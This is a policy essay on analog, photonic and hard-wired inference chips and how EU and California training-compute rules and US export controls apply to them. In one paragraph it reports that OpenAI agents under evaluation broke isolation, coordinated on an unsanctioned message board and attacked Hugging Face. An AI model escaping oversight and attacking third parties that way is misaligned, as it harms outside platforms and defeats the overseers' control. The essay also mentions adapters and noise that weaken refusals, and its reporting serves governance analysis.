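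NVIDIA and AMD have since each bought into one of these designs. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade report, NVIDIA reportedly licensed Groq's inference technology for $20 billion in December 2025 and presented a Groq 3 processor the following March. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to run its chips alongside AMD's Instinct graphics chips. AMD's stated reason is that inference is among the fastest-growing parts of the market and the work is becoming more specialized (Davison, *AMD buys Taalas to advance AI inference*, 2026). Because both companies already sell chips that train, they have little reason to add training to the Groq and Taalas designs.

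OpenAI made a similar choice with Jalapeño, an inference chip it developed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) calls it "a blank-slate design for modern LLM inference". The company reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as comparable NVIDIA systems on three open models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training new models, which leaves OpenAI highly dependent on NVIDIA and other suppliers. OpenAI expects to keep using those suppliers' chips for both training and inference (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026).

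Google has moved toward separate chips for training and inference. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google said it used to roughly alternate between TPUs optimized for inference and TPUs optimized for training, but in 2026 it made both. Circuits that only one job uses still take up chip area and power during the other, and Google now has enough training and inference work to justify two designs.

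But specialization has not taken training away from the inference version. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, compare the two:

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations a second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB a second | 8.6 TB a second |
| Fast memory on the chip | 128 MB | 384 MB |
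| Chips in one tightly linked group | 9,600 | Up to 1,024 active |

Google's inference chip, the 8i, has 80% of the training chip's peak arithmetic speed and more memory. A full group of 1,024 could perform about 10¹⁹ 4-bit operations a second. At a fifth of that rate, it would complete the estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining in 54 days and reach 10²⁶ in about a year and a half. These times assume that the links between chips are fast enough and that the model can be trained in 4-bit arithmetic, but this much computation is well within the range of a serious training run. Google also intends the 8i for post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

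Companies have less commercial reason to build training into every chip than they did ten years ago, but that doesn't make training any harder to add to a digital chip.

### What the digital record can't settle

Every chip line that went from inference-only to training was digital. The engineers had left out features they already knew how to build, and the same factories could make those features from the same transistors. The record therefore helps a lot in predicting whether the next digital inference chip will gain training, but rather little in predicting whether an analog one will.

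The record is also small and selective. Five large or well-funded companies added training, while Groq, Etched and Taalas stayed with inference. The record omits startups that failed before trying, so a count of successes would overstate the odds of adding training, even for digital chips.

A better way to use the record is to check, for each feature a chip lacks, whether its designers left it out or the device physics prevents it. A new design can add a feature that was left out, but a physical limit can be overcome only with a different material or device, or with extra digital hardware that does the job instead.

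| What is missing | In a digital chip | In an analog or photonic chip |
|---|---|---|
| Finer numbers | Design choice | Mostly physical, since each extra bit roughly doubles a converter's power |
| Frequent, tiny weight changes | Design choice | Physical where memory cells hold the weights |
| The transposed product | Design choice | Design choice, though it needs circuits on both edges of a crossbar |
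| Multiplying errors by inputs to form gradients | Usually present already, since the multipliers accept any two matrices | Physical for stored weights, unless the cells take pulsed updates |
| Memory for activations and the optimizer | Design choice | Design choice, but the memory is digital |
| Links between chips | Design choice | Design choice |
| Software | Design choice | Design choice |

When only design choices keep a chip from training, the early signs of a change are product plans, new hires and orders for high-bandwidth memory, and the change can come within a couple of years. When the obstacle is physical, the first signs will be laboratory measurements of better cells in large arrays. Electrochemical memory (ECRAM), with its thousands of nearly even steps, could provide such cells if manufacturers learn to build it at scale.

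The last column can be misleading, because a maker can supply the missing parts digitally, as in the hybrid designs described earlier, and truthfully sell the result as a training system.

### The test applied to four chips

OpenAI has published nothing that points to a physical obstacle to training on Jalapeño, its digital inference chip. The chip has rewritable memory, a network that joins many chips into one system, and enough programmability that engineers, with help from AI, got three open models they hadn't planned for running well on it within two months. Shan, Xie and Nanos, who tested the chip in OpenAI's labs, were surprised to find it fairly general and not over-specialized for any one part of inference (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026). "Not designed for training" may therefore mean only that training on it would be inefficient. To settle that, we would need to know all the number formats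 it supports, the bit width of its sums and the speed of its links.

A successor to OpenAI's chip could train models well. OpenAI is far along in developing a second generation and has begun work on a third, and it has promised that they will be faster and more efficient, without mentioning training. The wait could be shorter than Google's. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, starting from the hiring of the first team. On either count, a rule that treats a digital chip as harmless because this year's version only does inference could be out of date within two years.

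A redesign could add transposed reads, memory and links to an array of the IBM ReRAM cells that Falcone and colleagues measured. It could not by itself fix the cells, which have only about 22 usable states, wear out, and have conductance that rises and falls unevenly.

The digital designers started without a trade-off between speed and accuracy in writing weights. The first TPU could load a fresh tile of 65,536 weights in 256 clock cycles, or about 0.37 microseconds, with every value exact and negligible wear. Writing the same number of IBM-type cells one at a time, at 11 pulses of 60 nanoseconds each, takes about 43 milliseconds, more than 100,000 times as long, and leaves errors of up to 2%. Pulsing the whole array at once takes only nanoseconds, but leaves the cells' final values unchecked.

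A successor that can train models would most likely be a hybrid, with digital circuits computing the gradients. Training a large model inside the array would require better cells, or a large-scale demonstration that methods like Tiki-Taka can compensate for poor ones.

The photonic core ZEN-2 is the least clear case. It holds its weights as interferometer settings, so it has no memory cells to wear out, and it has already trained on a toy problem. Some of what it lacks is engineering, such as a larger grid, faster weight setting, and electronics to store activations and run the optimizer.

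The physical obstacle is precision. The chip has 8 to 10 effective bits, far fewer than the 32 bits that even 4-bit digital training keeps for its sums. To train a large model, a photonic successor would need sums that are accurate enough over hundreds of billions of tokens. The whole system would also have to beat a digital chip once the converters and memory are counted, or few people would buy it for training. Photonic chips that store weights in phase-change material belong in the same category as the ReRAM array.

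**Taalas's HC1** is a hard-wired chip. No successor of this type can train its main weights, because a chip with rewritable weights would no longer be hard-wired. If each optimizer step required a new chip, the 447,000 steps in the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run would take about 75,000 years at Taalas's pace of two months per chip.

A later version of the Taalas chip could compute the gradients needed to train adapters if Taalas added memory for activations and a way to multiply by the transposed weights. AMD may never pursue this, since it plans to put Taalas chips in the same racks as graphics chips that can already compute those gradients.

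## Applying training-compute and export rules to an analog or photonic chip

Two kinds of rule could affect an analog or photonic chip. Training-compute rules put duties on a model's developer, whichever chips the developer used. Export rules put duties on a chip's seller based on how fast the chip can calculate, regardless of what the buyer uses it for.

### Rules that count a model's training operations

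The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission can fine developers from August 2, 2026.

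California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Operations counted | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
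| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Not named, but covered by general wording on work that improves the model before deployment | Reinforcement learning counts, but the law doesn't name generation separately |
| A version modified by another company | That company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute | That company has duties only if it used enough compute itself to pass the threshold |

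The EU entries on synthetic data and fine-tuning come from recital 111 of the Act, and the one-third test comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10²⁶. That version also covered distilled models, which are trained on a frontier model's outputs, if their own computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislative leaders on amendments that bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Many summaries describe the bill as it passed in June 2025, so they may not match the amended text.

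These differences in counting can determine whether a rule applies to a large model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Generating about three trillion tokens of synthetic training text with a model of that size would add 3 × 10²³ operations and bring the total to the threshold.

Companies that only move a finished model onto analog chips stay far below these limits. By the earlier estimates, hardware-aware retraining takes less than 3% of the original computation, and training an adapter takes much less. The limit in the Commission's guidelines is 33%. A company that prepares someone else's frontier model for an analog chip would therefore not normally become its developer under either law, though the original developer would keep its duties.

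Inference chips are most likely to affect the compute count in reinforcement learning. Suppose a project used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to update weights and 4.5 times as many to generate answers, which is the upper estimate of that ratio for INTELLECT-2. If generation counts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which passes California's threshold. If it doesn't, the project stays below the threshold. Counting generation is the more natural reading, because reinforcement learning can't happen without the generated answers.

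### What counts as an operation when light or current multiplies

Neither the EU nor the California law mentions analog computing. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as a mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which computers store as an integer and an exponent. A current flowing through a memory cell is neither a floating-point number nor an integer, so both laws, read literally, could leave out all the multiplications inside an analog array.

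In a hybrid training system, this reading would effectively triple the threshold. Digital circuits do about 2PD of the 6PD operations, so a developer could train a model with the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁶ operations before the digital part reached 10²⁶. If the system also computed its gradients in the array, the developer could have almost no operations to count. The New York bill of 2025 left less room for this argument because it referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples.

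A regulator would have good reason to reject the literal reading, since the laws use computation as a sign of what a model can do, and the model is the same whichever physical process did the multiplication. The loophole is also theoretical for now, because physical analog training is still trillions of times smaller than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could exploit it sooner when generating outputs for reinforcement learning, because that step needs only chips that run models.

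Once analog multiplications count toward training compute, someone has to estimate how many there were. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. The other applies a formula such as 6PD, based on the model rather than the hardware.

On analog hardware, the two methods can give very different answers:

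- A chip that averages four readings to reduce noise does four multiplications where the model needs one.
- In multi-tile residual learning, one multiplication by a weight becomes several physical ones.
- The stated speed of the photonic chip ZEN-2 counts each signed product twice, once for each wavelength.

The model-based method avoids these problems because it counts the arithmetic the network needs. It also doesn't depend on a chipmaker's peak speed, which for an analog chip may leave out the time to load weights. But its formula, 6PD, assumes backpropagation. For training that uses only forward passes, such as evolution strategies, the count should be 2 operations per parameter for each token in every pass, including those of every perturbed copy. Because forward-only pretraining is very inefficient, such a run could cross a threshold even if it produces a much weaker model than the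 rule was meant to cover.

### The 2022 export test for analog chips

The main export rule for AI chips comes from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule's first version, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license to send fast AI chips to China. It tested analog hardware separately, in paragraph 3A090.a.3 of the control list. That paragraph covered chips with "one or more analog, multi-value, or multi-level 'primitive computational units'" whose "processing performance measured in TOPS multiplied by 8" reached 4,800 across the whole chip. TOPS means trillions of operations per second, so the limit was 600 TOPS. If a chip had both digital and analog units, the exporter added their scores.

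The factor of 8 treated every analog operation as an 8-bit one, so exporters did not have to decide how many bits a voltage or a beam of light represents. The rule's list of computational units included analog multipliers, memristors, photonics and "analog or multi-level nonvolatile weights", which covers nearly every design discussed so far.

Under the second test, a chip needed a license only if its connections to chips other than volatile memory could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. An analog chip with slower connections was exempt, however fast it calculated.

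*Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) wrongly puts this rule's analog threshold at 38,400 TOPS (4,800 multiplied by 8), which is 64 times the real limit. Its broader argument is sounder. Gupta and Reddie warned that thresholds based on whole-chip performance miss specialized accelerators, and that the speed of links between chips matters little when one large chip holds all the data and does all the work. An analog chip that stores a whole model in its arrays would be such a case.

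The rule also counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit updated an output from N inputs, and it treated each adjustable weight as an input. Multiplying 16 signals by 16 weights and adding the results takes 16 multiplications and 15 additions, or 31 operations. Under the rule, N was 32, so the same calculation counted as 63 operations.

### The text that replaced it

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed all four original tests, including the analog one. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records a commenter's complaint that the 2022 rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and introduced a new measure, total processing performance (TPP). It also dropped the test of links between chips, according to the National Law Review.

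The eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the regulations, gives the formula as it stood on August 12, 2026:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula counts a multiply-accumulate step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a total, as two operations. It uses the bit length of the longer input to the multiplication and the chip's theoretical maximum speed. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest score applies.

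| Entry on the control list | TPP | Performance density | Where a license may be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Worldwide |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Worldwide |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | China and various other countries |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | China and various other countries |

Below 4,800, these entries apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers. The worldwide scope of 3A090.a dates from a January 2025 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, but the rule's wording was still in the August 2026 text. The online edition flagged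 pending changes to this part of the federal code, so an exporter should check for later amendments.

The new text is simpler for digital chips but less clear for analog ones. Both entries cover integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", so a purely analog chip seems to fall outside them. But a note lists in-memory processors among the chips covered, and the formula adds up the scores of "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without limiting these to digital units. Nearly every practical analog chip also contains some digital processing. The maker of such a chip could argue that only the digital part counts. BIS could answer that the digital part brings the chip under the rule, and that the formula then counts the analog units too. A maker whose chip is near a threshold would need an advisory opinion from BIS, which has a procedure for issuing them.

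The exporter also has to choose a bit length, since the fixed factor of 8 no longer applies. The options include the resolution of the input converters, the advertised number format and the effective number of bits. A chip with 16-bit input converters but 8 effective bits could score twice as high if the exporter uses the converter resolution instead of the effective number of bits.

Performance density is harder still to apply. It is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors. A photonic die without them adds nothing to the area, and if no other die counts, the calculation divides by zero. If the package also includes a small control die that does count, the density can be very high. A photonic system with a TPP of 1,600 and a 100-square-millimeter control die of this kind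 would have a density of 16, nearly three times the 5.92 limit.

### Scoring a photonic core

ZEN-2 has a stated peak of 51.2 trillion operations a second. That figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the factor of 2 is included. With 8-bit inputs,

51.2 × 8 = 409.6

This is about 410, which is less than a tenth of the 4,800 threshold and about a quarter of the lowest figure in either entry. ZEN-2 would also have scored 410 on the 2022 test if BIS had accepted the stated speed. The table shows how other ways of counting change the result and includes two chips described earlier.

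| Chip and method | Trillion operations a second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEN-2, stated peak | 51.2 | 8 | 410 |
| ZEN-2, each signed product counted once | 25.6 | 8 | 205 |
| ZEN-2, by the 2022 rule's 2N − 1 count | 100.8 | 8 | 806 |
| Lightmatter's processor, stated peak | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| Taalas HC1, at 17,000 tokens a second | About 270 | 8 (assumed) | About 2,200 |

ZEN-2 stays well below 1,600 by every method, so it needs no license under 3A090 however the ambiguities are resolved. It falls under a lower tier, 3A991.p, which starts at 8 trillion operations a second at any bit length. That tier carries only anti-terrorism controls, which restrict sales to far fewer destinations.

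The score is a poor measure of whether ZEN-2 could train a large model, because it leaves out the time to load weights, the precision of the sums, and the memory for activations and the optimizer. A score above 4,800 wouldn't show that a photonic chip could train one, either. Peak speed is a more useful guide for digital accelerators, because they usually meet the other requirements for training.

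HC1, which can't train its main weights, scores about five times as high as ZEN-2, which has trained a small network. HC1's score is a rough minimum based on its reported speed for one user. At that score, whether HC1 needs a license would depend on its performance density.

A low score also does not limit what a buyer could do with many chips, because the thresholds apply to one chip at a time. Twelve ZEN-2 cores have the same combined peak as one digital chip at the 4,800 threshold. For training, however, adding cores would not help much. Even at full speed, a single core would take about 62,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 cores would take six years, not counting the time spent loading weights or moving data.

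Other parts of the control list can apply to a photonic system even if its optical core scores low. Entry 3A002.h covers equipment that performs analog-to-digital conversion at 8 or 9 bits and more than 1.3 billion samples a second, if it also outputs, stores or processes the results. A photonic processor with fast converters could meet that description. The entry uses the converter's nominal resolution and explicitly excludes the effective number of bits, so conversion noise doesn't lower the classification.

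Factories must also generally presume that a package is a controlled data-center chip if it contains logic made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process and has at least 30 billion transistors. A data sheet from an approved or authorized designer can overcome this presumption. Lightmatter's package has about 50 billion transistors, so the presumption would apply if its electronics use such a process, even though its score is only 1,048.

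### The dispute over chips used mainly for inference

The export rule has always been about more than training. In its 2023 explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was concerned about China's use of advanced chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models. The harder question is how strictly to control a chip that is useful mainly for deployment.

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, examined this question for general-purpose processors (CPUs). Makers have added matrix circuits to CPUs, and some now exceed thresholds that BIS probably did not intend for them. Among more than 900 AI chip products, CSET found three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip that may need a full export license for China, and 13 Intel processors that may qualify for a faster procedure. To the researchers' knowledge, buyers who use CPUs for AI mainly run existing models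 on them.

CSET points out that exempting these CPUs could still help China train models indirectly. Chinese companies could run existing models on the CPUs and use their scarce AI chips to develop new models. A company that used half of its AI chips for inference could double the number available for training by moving all of its inference to CPUs.

The same argument applies to analog and photonic chips, and it doesn't require them to train anything. Its strength depends on how much inference they can take over. A chip that can run only small models with short texts would free few of the digital chips that serve large models.

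CSET also gives reasons against export controls. US makers could easily disable the matrix circuits and sell slower versions, as Intel and NVIDIA have done with other products. Chinese customers might switch to domestic processors for fear of losing access, and lost sales could weaken US companies such as Intel, which earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China.

NVIDIA cut the H20's arithmetic speed to fit the 2023 export limits but kept its fast memory, so the chip remained good at inference. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and in July the government said it would grant licenses.

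In January 2026 the government went further and eased exports of the much faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments can't exceed half of US sales of the same product, a US laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial remains for the same chips shipped from outside the US.

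In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) describe the H200 as well suited to both large-scale training and inference. They cite an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20. The new policy therefore can't be justified by saying the chip is only good for running models. They consider it unresolved whether the controls should cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions under which it develops.

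The memory limit in the January rule measures inference capability better than arithmetic speed alone does, but only for conventional chips. The limit covers bandwidth to DRAM, a chip's separate main memory, and a weight-stationary chip could run a model quickly with little of that bandwidth. Such a chip might still not qualify for the new route because, according to the rule's summary, a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared. That requirement would exclude an analog processor launched later.

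China is also developing photonic chips. On June 11, 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the startup Lightelligence opened a laboratory for photonic computing chips and systems. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes the laboratory as a response to US restrictions. Lightelligence's shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong that April, and the company says it was the first to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale. Neither the laboratory nor the share price is evidence that such chips can train large models. US thresholds apply to a chip made abroad only if US technology, software or equipment was used to make it. A Chinese company that avoided all of these could sell its photonic chips in China even if they exceeded the thresholds.

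## Deciding what a training rule can still achieve when deployment spreads

Developers may keep training large models on digital clusters while analog, photonic and hard-wired chips make those models cheap to run almost anywhere. In that case, a training-compute rule would put duties on a handful of companies, while many thousands of other people would decide what the models do. The rule's value would depend on what a government can do before the weights leave the developer's control, and on how much of the danger arises afterwards.

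### The case for a trigger at training

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for regulating AI through computing power. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Large installations are easy to detect, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, regulators can count the operations chips perform, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

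A large training run is visible because of the chips and power it needs. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. At one kilowatt per chip, they draw 32 megawatts around the clock. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a figure for BLOOM, an earlier open language model, that works out to a power draw of 0.15 megawatts.

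Sastry and colleagues made the same claim about large-scale deployment, but cheap inference chips would weaken that half of it without making training clusters any harder to find. A card in an office computer draws too little power to stand out on the grid. Governments would also find such cards harder to withhold, because some of the analog arrays described earlier were made on 14-nanometer and 130-nanometer processes, which more factories can run than the most advanced ones.

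A training rule can also apply early. According to the California Department of Technology's page on state law SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The state therefore knows whom to hold responsible months before the model has users, and it deals with one company instead of everyone who later runs the model.

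*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. This evidence stays useful when deployment spreads. If a developer's tests show that a model can help with a certain kind of attack, that finding applies to a copy on an analog card as much as to one in a data center.

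The weak part of a training rule is checking compliance. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. Software that classifies data-center jobs by their power and network use has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, there would be many false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it flags 9 or 10 training runs and about 50 other jobs. Meters built into the chips would be more direct, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely enough.

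### Nobody can recall released weights

Once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, correct it or see who is using it. An adapter can weaken the model's refusals, and a training rule can't undo that.

Attackers already use such models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not novel. Many of the cheap models were probably too small to reach any training threshold. If so, the rules would not have covered them even on the day of release.

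Defenders of training rules can argue that a model nobody can recall after release should be examined beforehand, and that a training trigger identifies it in time. This is a good argument for models above the threshold whose developers obey the law, but it doesn't apply to smaller models or to those from developers outside the law's reach.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a second answer, that weights alone may become less valuable. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task to perform at its best, a thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for that computation. Cheap inference chips reduce this cost, so they make stolen and published weights more useful again. Ord makes an exception for someone who wants only a few very good answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons. Such a person can afford a lot of computation per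 answer on any hardware.

### More computation at answer time raises ability after training

A model often does better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Ord cites work by Epoch AI which found that multiplying the computation used to answer a question (inference) by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying pretraining computation by 3 to 10. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might therefore match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference.

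That example falls within Epoch's wide estimate, which is that making up a thousandfold difference in training takes between 1,000 and about 2 million times the inference. The gains from extra inference also often level off after a few factors of ten, as Ord acknowledges, and they are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

The same exchange rate gives a rough idea of how much a better inference chip matters. Büchel and colleagues estimated a 3.6-fold energy advantage for analog inference. If the cost of running a model fell by the same factor and the user spent the savings on longer answers, the effect would equal 1.8 to 3.6 times as much pretraining. This would modestly weaken California's threshold, because a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations might then perform like one trained near or somewhat above the threshold, before subtracting what it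 loses to analog noise.

Ord would keep the thresholds anyway. Heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above them. Regulators can address part of the problem by requiring developers to test models with large amounts of inference compute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

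### Many copies can matter as much as one model

A training-compute rule treats a model the same whether one copy is running or a million, but the amount of harmful or useful work the model can do in a day depends on the number of copies.

The cluster that trained a model gives a first estimate of that number. Training takes 6PD operations, and a copy producing r tokens a second needs 2Pr operations a second. If training lasted t seconds, the same chips at the same efficiency can run

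copies = 6PD / (t × 2Pr) = 3D / (t × r)

The number of parameters cancels out. If training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took 90 days, and each copy generates 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 255,000 copies. The real number would be lower, because chips that generate text usually spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Ord reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates "millions."

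Ord expects longer reasoning to reduce the number of effective copies. With 100 times as much inference per task, the 255,000 copies could do the work of only about 2,500. But the formula counts only the chips that trained the model, and inference chips would add to the total. At its stated speed, one Taalas HC1 chip generates as many tokens as 340 copies running at 50 tokens a second, so 750 HC1 chips would match the cluster's output, although with a far weaker model.

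Copies can also cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evaluator METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. One developer ran all of them, so a duty on developers could in principle have covered them. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover them. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

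The remedy for copies that the developer runs itself is therefore to extend the developer's duties to testing and internal use. For copies that run elsewhere, a training rule can at most ensure that someone examined the model before it was copied, and it can't limit the number of copies.

### Capable models need less training compute each year

This objection most weakens the case for a fixed threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. California's definition also counts reinforcement learning, so these models fall below its threshold.

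The post calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Such agreements depend on unmonitored clusters being too small to train a dangerous model. If a capable model needs 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, the 90-day run described above takes about 3,200 chips and 3 megawatts, which is much easier to hide.

In a reply, the forum member Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that new techniques in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. On those guesses, training an equally strong model would still take 10²⁶ operations. These are one outsider's guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Whether monitoring works depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which cannot be determined from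 a figure for most models. Kaplan, too, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Even so, if efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed to match a 10²⁶ model would fall to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about two years. Rule-writers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to pick out the few largest projects of the day has to follow the size of those projects, which has mostly grown. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ for the second purpose.

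In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using models to reach a given benchmark score was also falling, by about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. These are prices for running models, so they provide little direct evidence about training compute. At 13-fold a year, costs fall by a factor of 3.6, the simulated advantage of the analog system, in about six months. Deployment is therefore likely to spread on digital chips whether or not analog ones succeed.

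### One model deployed in three ways

In each of the cases below, the original developer is in the United States, trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and has duties to publish and report under a rule like California's. The cases differ in who else has duties and in what anyone can still stop.

| | Closed model on the developer's own inference chips | Open-weight model on analog cards | Hard-wired model sold as a product |
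|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties under the training rule | The developer, which also runs the model | The developer only | The developer; the chipmaker only if it trained the model |
| Last point at which one party controls every copy | None, unless the weights leak | Publication of the weights | The order to the factory, if the weights are otherwise secret |
| What someone can stop afterwards | The whole service, or one user's access | New versions, and sales of new cards | Further production and sales; units already sold only through a recall |
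| Who can correct a flaw | The developer, for everyone at once | Each owner, if willing | The maker, through an adapter that the owner installs |

When a model is closed, the type of chip hardly matters. The developer can change the weights, suspend an account or switch off the service, and it can see how customers use the model. A training rule works well here because the company it regulates also controls the model. The main gap is use inside the company. SB 53 requires periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but that does not amount to outside supervision. Ord notes that the EU's duties apply only once a model is on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve a model internally without outsiders knowing.

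Another company retrains the open-weight model to tolerate analog noise. This takes too little computation to make that company a developer under the California or EU rules. The company, the card maker and the cards' users therefore have no duties under the training rule, although other laws still apply to them.

Nobody in this chain has to repeat the safety tests, even though the model has changed. In the simulations described earlier, chip noise appeared to weaken Phi-3-mini's refusals, so a user who skips the retraining may run a model that behaves differently from the one the developer tested.

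The size of the hardware still offers some protection. At the density of the flash chip from IBM and Micron, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cover about 330,000 square millimeters, or more than 400 very large chips. Such a system would fill a room, and a government could identify its maker and owner. A model with 8 billion parameters would need only about two such chips. Analog hardware would therefore spread small models first, and most of those are below the thresholds.

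A factory has to make a hard-wired model before anyone can sell it. Taalas needs two months for this, which gives a government some time to act if it knows about the order. The chips can also be counted, because buyers can't copy them like files, and a maker that keeps sales records can trace them and offer replacements. But a chip that works offline keeps working whatever its maker decides, and its main weights never change. If the weights are also available as a file, stopping the chip removes only one way to run the model.

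Today's hard-wired models, with 8 billion parameters, would almost certainly fall outside the rule. A developer would have to train a model of that size on more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and more than 2,000 trillion to reach California's. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 45 trillion. Hard-wiring DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 200 chips with HC1's capacity.

### Keeping the training trigger

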